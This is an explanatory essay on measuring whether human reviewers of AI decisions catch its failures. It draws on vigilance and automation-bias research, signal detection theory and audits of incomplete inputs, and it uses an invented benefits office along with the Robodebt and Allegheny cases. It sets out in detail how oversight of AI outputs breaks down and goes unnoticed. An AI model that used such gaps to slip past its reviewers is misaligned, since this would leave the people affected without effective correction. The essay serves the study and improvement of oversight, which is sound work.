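# Testing whether human reviewers of AI decisions catch failures

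## What is being tested when a person reviews an AI decision?

In human review of AI decisions, an AI system makes or recommends a decision and a person, the reviewer, checks it and can change or stop it. Public bodies and companies use human review for welfare claims, credit, recruitment and medical diagnosis, and some laws, including the EU's AI Act, require human oversight of high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Testing the review means finding out whether it reduces those risks.

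Typically, the reviewer opens a file on a screen, reads a recommendation such as "refuse", and either approves it or chooses something else. The software stores the outcome with the reviewer's name and the time, and this record looks the same whether the reviewer read the whole file or none of it. Organisations often treat the record as evidence that a person was in control. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that it may be poor evidence that anyone could have detected or stopped a harmful decision. They call it "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer exists but cannot in practice judge independently.

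Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, describes the scheme in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices, but many processed them without proper review, under targets that put volume ahead of accuracy.

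### An invented benefits office

In this invented example, a benefits office handles 10,000 claims a month. For each claim, an AI system reads the claimant's file and recommends paying or refusing, and a reviewer then decides. The recommendation is wrong for 200 of the claims, often because the software failed to load a page of the file. A missing page is one kind of incomplete input, where data the decision depends on is absent, cut off, out of date, or a default value that the software filled in without flagging it.

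Of the recommendations the reviewers check, 200 are wrong, which makes the prevalence of failures 2%. Reviewers reverse 54 of the 200, so their catch rate is 27%. The catch rate is the share of failures they see that they notice and act on. The other 146 wrong decisions are issued under a reviewer's name.

The office's ordinary statistics show very little of this. Suppose, for simplicity, that reviewers never change a correct recommendation. They would then approve 9,946 claims out of 10,000, or 99.46%. A perfect reviewer would approve 98%, and someone who clicked "approve" every time without reading would approve 100%. A manager who does not already know how many recommendations were wrong cannot tell where the staff fall within that two-point range. Kasneci and Kasneci similarly argue that if most outputs go through unchanged, the model may be good or the review may be a formality.

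The override rate, the share of AI decisions that reviewers change, has a similar weakness because it counts both justified changes and false alarms, which are objections to correct decisions. A reviewer who changed 54 sound recommendations and missed all 200 bad ones would have the same 0.54% override rate as the staff in the example.

False alarms also matter when interpreting a catch rate. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 200 failures but raise 9,800 false alarms. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, uses signal detection theory to distinguish sensitivity, which is how well the overseer tells flawed work from sound work, from the criterion, which is how much evidence of a problem the overseer wants before rejecting. A catch rate can rise because reviewers have become better at recognizing flawed work or because they now reject on less evidence,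 and only a count of false alarms can show which has happened.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

What has to be true of a reviewer before any catching can happen? The most useful answer comes from a group of psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, begin from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. A person can do that reliably only if some available action would avert the harm, if they can actually carry it out, if they know about the risk and the remedy, and if they want to apply it. Oversight is effective, on their account, if and only if the person meets all four conditions:

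- Power to intervene, which they call causal power. The reviewer can change the system's output or its effects. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option".
- Access to information, or epistemic access. The reviewer knows enough about the case, the system and the possible remedies. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Agency. Sterz and colleagues say "self-control", meaning that the person can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a job so dull that an ordinary person's mind wanders.
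- Fitting intentions. The reviewer wants to reduce the risk and has no conflicting aim that wins out.

The EDPS uses the word "agency", which shifts the meaning slightly towards the freedom to override a system without fear of the consequences. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers had formal authority to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes, so their advisers could be attentive and well informed and still have no real say.

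If a reviewer in the benefits office has no way to find out that a page is missing, they lack access to information, however hard they try. Sterz and colleagues add that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they have sufficient power, knowledge and self-control, so on their view the reviewer is not to blame for that error. Gaube and colleagues warn of a similar problem at the institutional level, an illusion of control in which people are given responsibility for preventing harm but not the means to prevent it.

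The four conditions do not measure effectiveness. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and they keep words such as "sufficient" deliberately vague because different settings demand different amounts. An office could conclude on paper that its reviewers meet all four conditions and still not know what share of failures they catch.

### The steps between a wrong recommendation and a reversal

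Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring requires that the relevant information is available and that the person notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervention requires that the person is able to act and that the action is feasible. Following a single failure through the review of an individual decision in the same way gives five steps, each of which can fail separately.

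| Step | Wrong recommendations remaining | Share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommendation is wrong | 200 | |
| Case reaches a reviewer | 200 | 100% |
| Fault is detectable | 150 | 75% |
| Reviewer opens the evidence | 90 | 60% |
| Reviewer recognises the fault | 60 | 67% |
| Reviewer reverses the decision | 54 | 90% |

Multiplying the shares gives the catch rate, 1 × 0.75 × 0.60 × 0.67 × 0.90 ≈ 0.27. Nearly three quarters of the failures get through, even though no single step in the table looks disastrous.

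Reviewers in the invented office see every case, but many organisations review only a sample, or only the cases that software has flagged. If the office sent a random half of its claims to reviewers, they would see about 100 of the wrong recommendations and reverse about 27. Their catch rate would still be 27%, but the end-to-end catch rate, the share of all failures stopped anywhere in the process, would fall to 13.5%. The share reviewed can be much smaller than half. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that monitoring software at the AI company Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, of which people review about 50. A catch rate measured on those 50 would reveal little about failures in the rest.

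A failure is detectable if a competent person could notice it from information the reviewer could access. Suppose that in 150 of the invented cases, the reviewer can open the original scan with one click, or a footer reads "page 3 of 4" and there is no page 4. In the other 50, the reviewer has no access to any information that would indicate something is missing.

The next and largest loss is the 60 detectable cases in which the reviewer never opens the evidence. Psychologists describe two habits that produce this. Automation complacency is checking a system less than its real failure rate warrants, and automation bias is using its output as a substitute for looking at the evidence. These habits lead to errors of commission, such as approving a wrongful refusal because the system recommended it, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a missing page because no warning appeared.

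In 30 more cases, the reviewer opens the file but misses the fault. In the last 6, the reviewer sees the fault but lets the recommendation stand, perhaps for the reasons that held back the Polish advisers.

It helps to separate looking from recognising, because experiments show that review can fail at either step. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI model check AI-written briefs against company filings. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewing model checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in a brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. Lijo attributes the whole loss to reduced effort, which places it at the looking step. But the study used a single AI model as the reviewer, and its task was only to check whether figures matched a filing. Errors are harder to recognise for a person reviewing an untidy claim file.

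People do seem to fail at both. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 participants a series of programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but could be found by reading the code or running a well-chosen test. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. Some of those who missed a defect made only generic checks or never produced evidence that would have exposed it. Others had the evidence but misread it. In 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. This was a laboratory study of programming, with far more failures per task than a benefits office would see, so the 39% success rate does not transfer. The finding about confidence is still a good reason not to accept reviewers' own assurances as a test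 result.

### What the three tests examine

There are three practical ways to test a review, and they bear on different parts of the chain.

A test of information checks whether the reviewer could have detected the fault. It relies on a decision audit, which examines individual cases afterwards to establish what the reviewer could see, what they did and whether the result was right. In the benefits office, an audit that compared the original paper files with the reviewers' screens would find the 50 cases in which the reviewer could not have detected the fault, but it could not establish that anyone had looked at the evidence in the other 150.

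Time-to-decision, the active time between a case opening on the reviewer's screen and the reviewer's decision, helps test whether the reviewer looked at the case. If a file takes a competent person four minutes to read and the reviewer decided in ten seconds, the reviewer did not read it. But four minutes with the file open does not prove that the reviewer read it, since they may have been doing something else. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. Some of that gap may be the time they took to repair the defect after finding it.

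A seeded failure is a case with a known fault that a tester places in a reviewer's work to see whether the reviewer catches it. Because the tester knows how many faults were planted, they can calculate the share that reviewers caught, which ordinary approval records do not allow. Clean controls, which are cases the tester knows to be correct, are used to measure the rate of false alarms. The catch rate covers looking, recognising and acting together, so a low rate does not show whether reviewers failed to open the file or opened it and did not notice the fault. To distinguish the two, the tester also needs a log of what reviewers opened.

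The result also depends on which faults are planted. If the benefits office planted only detectable faults, similar in difficulty to the real ones, it should expect a result near 36%. That figure would fairly describe how well its reviewers perform, but it would overstate how well the whole process catches faults, because it would leave out the ones reviewers can't detect.

Published proposals already list these measures side by side. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper on software security, proposes measuring information by auditing decision records for missing fields, time by comparing the median review time with the time available, and vigilance by the catch rate on seeded faults. Kasneci and Kasneci list mean review time per case alongside the detection rate of seeded errors. Neither paper includes a test on real reviewers, so they support the logic of measuring separately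 but don't show what an organisation would find.

### Why 27% and 36% call for different repairs

The office has two valid catch rates. Reviewers reverse 54 of all 200 failures (27%) and 54 of the 150 detectable ones (36%). For a claimant whose case the system got wrong, the relevant rate is 27%, because it is the chance that the review will correct the error. A supervisor judging the reviewers should use the 36%, because it excludes failures that nobody in their position could have caught.

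If the office got its reviewers to open the evidence in every detectable case, and they recognised failures and acted on them at the same rates as before, they would reverse 90 failures, or 45% of the total. Even flawless reviewers would reverse only 150, because the remaining 50 cases contain nothing for them to find.

Suppose instead that the office repairs its screens, so that a missing page always shows, and the reviewers keep their habits. If the newly visible faults are as easy to spot as the old ones, reviewers would reverse 36% of 200, or 72. Doing both would bring the number to 120. (Repairing the scanner would be better still, since many of the recommendations would then be right in the first place.)

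In this office the reviewers' habits are the bigger problem, but no one could tell that from the overall catch rate of 27% alone. A second office might also reverse 54 of 200 failures a month when only 60 of the 200 are detectable. Its reviewers would be catching 90% of the detectable failures, and perfect vigilance would help only 6 more claimants a month. To catch the other 140, they would need better information on the screen. A manager who saw only the 27% at each office might well send both teams on the same training course.

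## Why do people miss failures in automation they are asked to check?

Reviewers in the hypothetical benefits office missed some faults because they never opened the evidence, and missed others with it open. Psychologists have studied both kinds of miss since the Second World War, mostly with radar screens, cockpit gauges and images of luggage. They know a good deal about when people miss things but agree less about why. A reviewer who has stopped looking and one who has become reluctant to object can have the same catch rate but may need different fixes.

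### The decline of vigilance over a watch

Allied aircrews hunting German submarines over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for hours, waiting for a small blip. According to *Workload Transition*, a report from the US National Research Council, they missed more and more signals as the watch went on, even though they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

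In Mackworth's clock test (1948), observers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one per second, and had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps at once. There were 12 double jumps in each half-hour, or about 0.7% of the movements. Observers missed about 16% of them in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and the miss rate rose slightly more over the rest of the two-hour watch. Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement.

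Signals this rare are typical of such experiments. According to Grier (2003), critical signals usually make up 2% to 5% of the events in a laboratory vigilance task, and may make up less in real work such as baggage inspection. In the benefits office, 2% of the recommendations are wrong, which is at the bottom of the laboratory range.

In other ways, office review is unlike the clock test. A double jump is gone in a second, while a claim file stays open until the reviewer decides. Reviewers also set their own pace and have to give an answer on every case. So Mackworth's result is a reason to look for a decline over a shift, but an office can't use it to predict how large the decline will be.

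### Bainbridge's ironies

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), an essay about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation tends to create this kind of work. She argued that designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, and then ask a person to watch the automation in case it fails. Citing Mackworth, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

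Bainbridge also argued that when a computer weighs more factors than a person can, or weighs them faster, the operator cannot follow the decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the organisation bought the computer because it thought human judgement was not good enough, it is odd to use human judgement to check the computer's output. She doubted that the common remedy of making operators keep a log would help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. For the same reason, a reviewer's stored approval may not show that they paid attention to the decision.

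Her essay contains arguments, not detection rates. Experimenters measured the effect she described about ten years later.

### Automation that behaves the same way all the time

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments that tested a total of 40 people on a simple flight simulator. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the first experiment, which had 24 participants.

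Each participant had three tasks on one screen. They kept a moving circle centred with a joystick, pumped fuel between tanks, and monitored four gauges showing temperature and pressure. They did the first two by hand, while software handled the gauges. In every ten-minute block, a gauge's pointer drifted off centre sixteen times. Usually the software detected the fault, lit a red warning and corrected it within four seconds. When the software failed, the green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks, but also that the software was not completely reliable and that they were responsible for catching its failures.

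One group had software of constant reliability, which always caught 14 of the 16 faults (87.5%) for some people and 9 (56.25%) for others. The other group's software alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Averaged over time, both groups had the same number of faults to catch.

The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the group with variable software did better in every later block. Its detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed at roughly a third. Both groups had detected most of the faults in practice sessions without automation, so the gauges were not hard to read. The variable group did not do better by neglecting its other work, since the two groups did equally well at tracking and fuel management.

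Parasuraman and colleagues explain the result with psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which a person forms a view of something early on and stops revising it. Software that always behaves the same way makes it easier to form such a view. The experimenters were surprised that it made no significant difference whether the constant software missed 2 or 7 faults per block, though with 24 people spread over four conditions, a modest difference could easily have gone undetected. When they switched the software off without warning for the last 20 minutes, the constant group caught more faults than before, but never as many as the variable group.

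The second experiment removed the joystick and fuel-tank tasks. With only the gauges to watch, participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. Competing work is therefore part of the reason people miss failures. A reviewer with a queue of other cases works in conditions closer to those of the first experiment.

Even the better software in this study missed one fault in eight, which is far worse than most organisations would accept. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore had the automation fail only once in a session of about half an hour. Many participants missed the failure, and more missed it when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten. A single failure is closer to real oversight, because anyone who has already seen several failures has been warned. But each participant can only catch or miss that one failure, so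 estimating a rate takes many participants.

### Errors of omission and commission

The failures in those experiments were silent, but many AI systems fail by recommending something wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied both situations in an experiment they published in 1999. Skitka gives the details in *Automation*, a final report to NASA.

Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, with 100 events that called for a button press. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. On 6 of the 100 events the aid said nothing, so the student could make an omission error. On another 6 it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted, so the student could make a commission error. The students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and the map, which were on the same screen, were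 always right.

| Events | Average correct, with the aid | Average correct, without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 on which the aid was silent | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). (Skitka at one point gives the first group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but 2.44 misses make it 59%, and only 59% is consistent with the group's total.) Students followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions (65%). Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all 6.

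The bottom row of the table shows that the aid still raised the total score. Whether an organisation should accept that trade depends on which events matter most. If the 12 events on which the aid failed were wrongful refusals of benefit and the other 88 were routine payments, a five-point overall gain would do little to make up for the refusals that reviewers missed.

Students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds. The students relied on the aid too much even though they underrated it, estimating on average that it announced 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Blind faith therefore does not fully explain their over-reliance.

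A follow-up experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Putting the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no difference to omission or commission errors, and neither did adding a second crew member to share the monitoring. Telling students during training that they must verify instructions did not help significantly either. Teaching students about both kinds of error and how to avoid them reduced commission errors but not omission errors. These students followed 2.59 of 6 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training.

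This result is a reason to doubt that adding a second reviewer will catch more failures, though these pairs were students and the second member also had arithmetic to do.

### Attention as the common cause

Researchers have studied complacency mostly in people supervising an automatic process, and automation bias in people taking advice from a decision aid. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both lines of research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and concluded that complacency and bias overlap and that attention is central to both.

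In the gauge experiment, the joystick and the fuel tanks drew attention away from the pointers. In Skitka's experiment, the aid's message gave students an answer before they had looked at the gauges, so looking seemed unnecessary. Either way, people give less attention to the raw evidence. They may not look at it, or they may look without taking it in, which would explain some of the 30 files in the benefits office that a reviewer opened to no effect. The habit is also hard to unlearn on the job, because skipping the check does no harm when the automation is right, and a person who skips it when the automation is wrong often never finds out.

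This account leaves out people who read and understand the contrary evidence but still defer to the system. Their problem is trust or authority, so paying more attention would not solve it.

Parasuraman and Manzey report complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and automation bias in teams as well as individuals. They conclude that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's follow-up suggests that explaining the errors to people can at least reduce the bias. Students who had received this explanation still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, compared with 64% for students given ordinary training.

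### Misses when targets are rare

People also miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, even if no automation is involved. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in "Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches", asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one image in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

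People miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare. This effect is separate from the vigilance decrement, in which detection declines with time on the task, although a long shift with few failures exposes a reviewer to both. Rare failures are missed partly because people stop searching too early. Volunteers who rarely found anything gave up sooner and answered "nothing there".

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that some of these misses happened because people had got used to pressing the same key and pressed it by mistake. When they let volunteers take back their last answer, most of the effect disappeared. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that with harder images, many misses remained even when people could correct themselves. Claim files are probably more like the harder images. Still, an "undo" button on the approval screen would be easy to add and might recover a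 few misses.

Suppose the benefits office improves its software so that only 20 recommendations a month are wrong instead of 200. Claimants are much better off, but the low-prevalence effect may well lower the reviewers' catch rate, so the office should not assume it is still 27%. The same effect can make a test that plants many failures misleading, because failures are more common in the test than in ordinary work.

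### Less willing to object, or less able to see

When a catch rate falls, signal detection theory can put a number on each of the two possible causes, lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. It assumes that each case looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, that bad cases look more suspicious on average, and that the reviewer objects when suspicion passes some threshold. In the simplest version, suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for good and bad cases. If H is the catch rate, F is the false-alarm rate and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, then

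sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means a better eye, and a higher c means more reluctance to object. These are three invented reviewers:

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
| Later, less willing to object | 50% | 2% | 2 | 1 |
| Later, less able to see | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 |

The last two reviewers catch the same share of failures. The first of them can still recognize failures as well as before and might catch more if objecting were easier, for instance if the office stopped asking for a written justification. The other needs a clearer screen, more training or a rest.

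Rarity seems to affect mainly people's willingness to report a target. In a 2007 follow-up, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found that as targets became rare, people raised fewer false alarms as well as catching fewer targets, which points to a shift in their criterion for reporting one. They also found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback were a partial remedy, helping people keep a useful criterion through the long stretches when targets were rare.

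Such a shift need not be irrational. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, and who counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, should set the criterion at

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the prevalence of failures. At 50% prevalence, c is 0. At 2%, with a d′ of 2, it is about 1.95, and the reviewer then catches only 17% of failures. Over 10,000 claims this reviewer makes about 180 mistakes. An equally sharp reviewer who kept c at 0 would catch 84% of the failures but make nearly 1,600 mistakes, almost all of them false alarms. An office that wants the 84% has to treat a missed failure as much worse than a false alarm (about 49 times worse, in this example), and to make sure its reviewers know that and do not suffer for objecting.

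Researchers still dispute how much of the decline over a watch comes from willingness and how much from ability. Many took it to be a real loss of sensitivity. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) objected that people in most vigilance tasks make hardly any false alarms, which distorts the usual measure. When the false-alarm rate F is already close to zero, it can hardly fall, so a person who becomes more reluctant to respond makes fewer catches but about as many false alarms. This looks just like a loss of sensitivity. Fraulini (2017), in *A critical examination of research theoretical underpinnings discussed in Thomson et al*, replied that Thomson et al.'s analyses do not capture how changes in bias and sensitivity can show up in signal detection theory.

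Some newer evidence favours those who doubt that people lose sensitivity during long tasks. In *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, 129 online participants judged whether the gap between two marks was larger than a set size. The experimenters varied the gap so that they could estimate momentary lapses of attention as well as sensitivity and bias. Between the first four minutes and the last four, they found decisive evidence that lapses increased and strong evidence that participants became more reluctant to respond, but very little evidence that sensitivity fell. Judging a gap is much simpler than reading a claim file, so the study does not settle which of these changes affect tired reviewers. But it suggests that an office should look for skipped or half-read files before concluding that its staff cannot recognise a fault.

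All these calculations require enough false alarms to estimate their rate. A reviewer whose true false-alarm rate is 2% will probably raise none in 20 clean cases. The observed rate is then 0, and z(0) has no finite value.

### Does a missed failure prove complacency?

Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, thought his colleagues were too quick to attribute missed faults to complacency. He and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued this in "Attention and Complacency" (2000), and Moray developed the argument in a 2003 paper. People who supervise several things at once have to divide their time between them, and it makes sense to look less often at the ones that rarely go wrong. Even someone who divides their time optimally will sometimes miss a fault because they were looking elsewhere when it happened, so a miss by itself is not evidence of complacency.

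In the gauge experiment, a fault stayed on the screen for ten seconds. A participant who glanced at the gauges every 30 seconds would have caught about one fault in three, which is roughly the rate of the constant group. Nobody can tell from the catch rate alone whether glancing every 30 seconds was too seldom.

Moray called for comparing how often a person checks with how often they ought to. The experimenter first has to work out the right rate from how often faults occur, how long they stay visible, how serious a miss is and what else the person has to do. The experimenter then has to record the person's checks, for example by tracking eye movements. A person who checks less often than the right rate is complacent, one who checks more often is sceptical, and one who checks at the right rate is, in Moray's word, "eutactic". Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) later built a measure of this kind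 by recording which of the relevant readings people opened before they accepted a diagnosis.

The classic experiments don't prove complacency by this standard, because they scored participants' responses but did not record where they looked. However, the variable group in the gauge experiment had the same screen, the same instructions and on average the same number of faults as the constant group, yet it caught more than twice as many and performed no worse on its other tasks. The constant group could apparently have checked more without neglecting those tasks. Skitka's results also suggest this, because students with the aid missed far more unannounced events and were no better at tracking. A defender of Moray could answer that checking takes effort even when no other task suffers, and that saving effort is reasonable when the aid is usually right. That is a fair point about the participants,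 but it does little to justify the arrangement if the person was there to catch the remaining failures.

The right amount of checking is easier to work out in case review than in a cockpit. In the benefits office, 150 files in 10,000 contain a detectable fault, and reviewers who open the evidence in such a file reverse the decision 60% of the time. Opening the evidence in a file picked at random therefore corrects a wrong decision 0.9% of the time, or about once in 111 files. At four minutes a file, each correction takes a little over seven hours of reading. That is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal takes away months of someone's income, but not if the decision concerns a £20 fee.

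The office has to make that judgement, since it sets the workload. A reviewer who skips files is complacent in Moray's sense if the office has decided that every file deserves four minutes and provides the time. But if its targets allow only one minute per file, the reviewer may be using that minute as well as anyone could, and the targets are at fault.

### From cockpit simulators to current AI

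Most of these experiments are more than twenty years old, and their participants were often students who pressed buttons in response to gauges. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies to see how automation bias appears in work with modern AI, in fields such as healthcare, law and public administration. They apply the older concept directly and note that research on its role in AI-driven workplaces is still limited.

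The mechanisms seem likely to carry over to AI review, since they depend on competing work, a long record of correct outputs and the rarity of failures, all of which are present there. Recent experiments fit this, including the study in which programmers felt confident about defects they had missed. The percentages from the older studies may not carry over. A pointer outside its range takes a second to see, while checking an AI system's summary of a claim may take several minutes of reading, so reviewers are more tempted to skip the check. An AI system can also give fluent reasons for a wrong answer, which Skitka's aid could not. Romeo and Conti discuss such explanations separately, because an explanation meant to help people judge a recommendation might instead persuade them to accept it.

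The older studies also made failures easier to catch in one respect. Skitka's students could see the correct readings on every event and had been told to trust them over the aid. A reviewer whose file is missing a page has no comparable source to check the AI's decision against.

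## Did the reviewer have the information needed to notice the failure?

Before an organisation judges its reviewers by the failures they missed, it has to find out which of those failures they could have noticed. It can do this with an information audit, which is a decision audit that focuses on what the reviewer saw and what else they could have found.

### How to run an information audit

The auditor starts with decisions the organisation knows were wrong, for instance because claimants won appeals or staff re-checked a random sample. For each one, the auditor reconstructs what the reviewer's screen showed at the moment of decision, because the case file may look different today if someone has since added a missing page or corrected an income figure.

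The auditor then lists everything the decision depended on. This list has to come from the rules for the benefit, because the file may not show that a page is missing. If the rules for a disability payment require a specialist's letter, the auditor lists the letter whether or not the office received one.

With the list and the screen side by side, the auditor sorts each failure by where the reviewer could have found evidence of it:

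- Visible on the screen. The footer reads "page 3 of 4" and there is no page 4.
- Reachable in the system. The screen looks complete, but the reviewer could have opened the original scan and seen the missing page.
- Obtainable only by asking someone. The claimant has the page at home, and no system the reviewer can open contains it.
- Undetectable. Nobody the reviewer could have asked had the information at the time, perhaps because the hospital had not yet written the letter.

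An auditor who already knows that page 4 is missing will find the footer obvious, and so may put too many failures in the first two classes. To correct for this, an independent expert who doesn't know which decisions were wrong should review the same records, with ample time and only the access rights the reviewer had. Records without faults should be mixed in as controls, because otherwise an expert who queried every file would appear to have found every fault.

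In the invented benefits office, where 200 recommendations a month are wrong, the two stages might give these results:

| Class | Auditor's first sort | After the expert's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Visible on the screen | 40 | 40 |
| Reachable in the system | 120 | 110 |
| Obtainable only by asking | 30 | 30 |
| Undetectable | 10 | 20 |

The auditor thought that 160 failures were detectable from the screen or the system. The expert found 150 of them, and the auditor moved the other 10 to the last class. The estimated ceiling on any reviewer's catch rate under the same conditions is therefore 150 out of 200, or 75%. This estimate could be wrong, because an expert can miss a failure on a bad day and a reviewer may know something about local employers that the expert does not. It is more reliable if two experts read the files separately and a failure counts as detectable when either finds it.

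Whether the 30 failures in the "asking" class count as detectable depends on what the reviewers' job includes. The office's reviewers do not normally contact claimants, and nothing in these files would prompt them to, so the failures count as undetectable. If the office told reviewers to phone every claimant before refusing a claim, and all 30 were refusals, the ceiling would rise to 90%. The ceiling also assumes ample time, so it is higher than reviewers with less time could reach. If an expert needs forty minutes to find a fault, a reviewer who has four cannot find it, but for lack of time rather than information.

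### Incomplete inputs and why people overlook them

A file can be incomplete in several ways, and some of them leave far fewer clues than others.

| Kind of gap | What the reviewer might see | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated document | A form that ends neatly after page 3 | A page count, or the original scan |
| Failed data link | "Previous claims: 0" | A message that the query failed |
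| Stale record | Last year's salary, with no date | The date of the record |
| Default value | An income figure that software filled in | A label saying that the figure is an estimate |
| Summary of partial evidence | A fluent paragraph about the claimant's health | A list of the documents behind the summary |

A reviewer can notice a wrong value when it contradicts other information in the file, such as when a claimant's age is given as 7 but the file also mentions their two grown-up children. When a page is missing, the reviewer has nothing to compare, so they have to remember what should be there and notice that it isn't. Psychologists have found a similar asymmetry in learning, called the feature-positive effect. People learn a rule more easily when the clue is the presence of something than when it is the absence.

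Missing information is even harder to notice when the software fills in a default such as 0 than when it leaves the box blank, because a zero looks like an answer. If the software stores both "no previous claims" and "we could not find out whether there were previous claims" as 0, the reviewer can't tell them apart on the screen, even though they call for different decisions.

An AI-written summary can hide missing pages. A summary of three pages from a four-page document reads as smoothly as a summary of all four, and the reviewer may never see the page footer that would have revealed the gap. Checking every sentence of the summary against the file does not solve this, because each sentence may be accurate. The reviewer has to read the source and ask what the summary left out. Many people do not even check every sentence. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals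 who use generative AI for clinical documents, respondents reported verifying 70% of the drafted text on average, although most had seen the tools make clinically relevant errors. The survey could not show whether they were skipping the passages least likely to be wrong or had become complacent.

Software is much better than people at detecting missing items, provided that someone has specified what should be there. It can compare the documents the rules require with those that arrived and print "3 of 4 pages received" at the top of the file. This moves a failure from the lower classes of the audit into the first.

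### The wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, workers on the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have had a risk-scoring tool to help them decide whether to "screen in" each report (send it for investigation). The tool uses administrative records to estimate how likely a child is to be removed from home or be the subject of another call, and shows the worker a single score from 1 to 20. If the estimated risk of removal reaches 18, the tool flags the case, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it without an investigation.

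Some time after the launch, the county discovered that live database queries had been returning zeros in place of the true values. A family with a long history in the welfare system could look like one with little or none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study what workers do when an algorithm is wrong. They recalculated the score each case should have had, compared it with the score the worker saw, and found that most of the errors were small.

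The tool showed workers only the score, not the values behind it, so they could not see the false zeros. But they had listened to the call or had the referral in front of them, and they could open the administrative system, which still held the correct data, so the fault was reachable in the audit's terms.

Workers took notice of the tool. They screened in about 45% of reports both before and after the launch, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among cases whose correct score would have triggered a flag. They also did not always follow the displayed score. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. Cases that should have had a flag went to investigation at roughly the same rate whatever score appeared, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

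The investigations gave some support to these choices. In the same 11–15 band, more than half of the screened-in families with an underestimated score later received services, compared with 15% of the other screened-in families.

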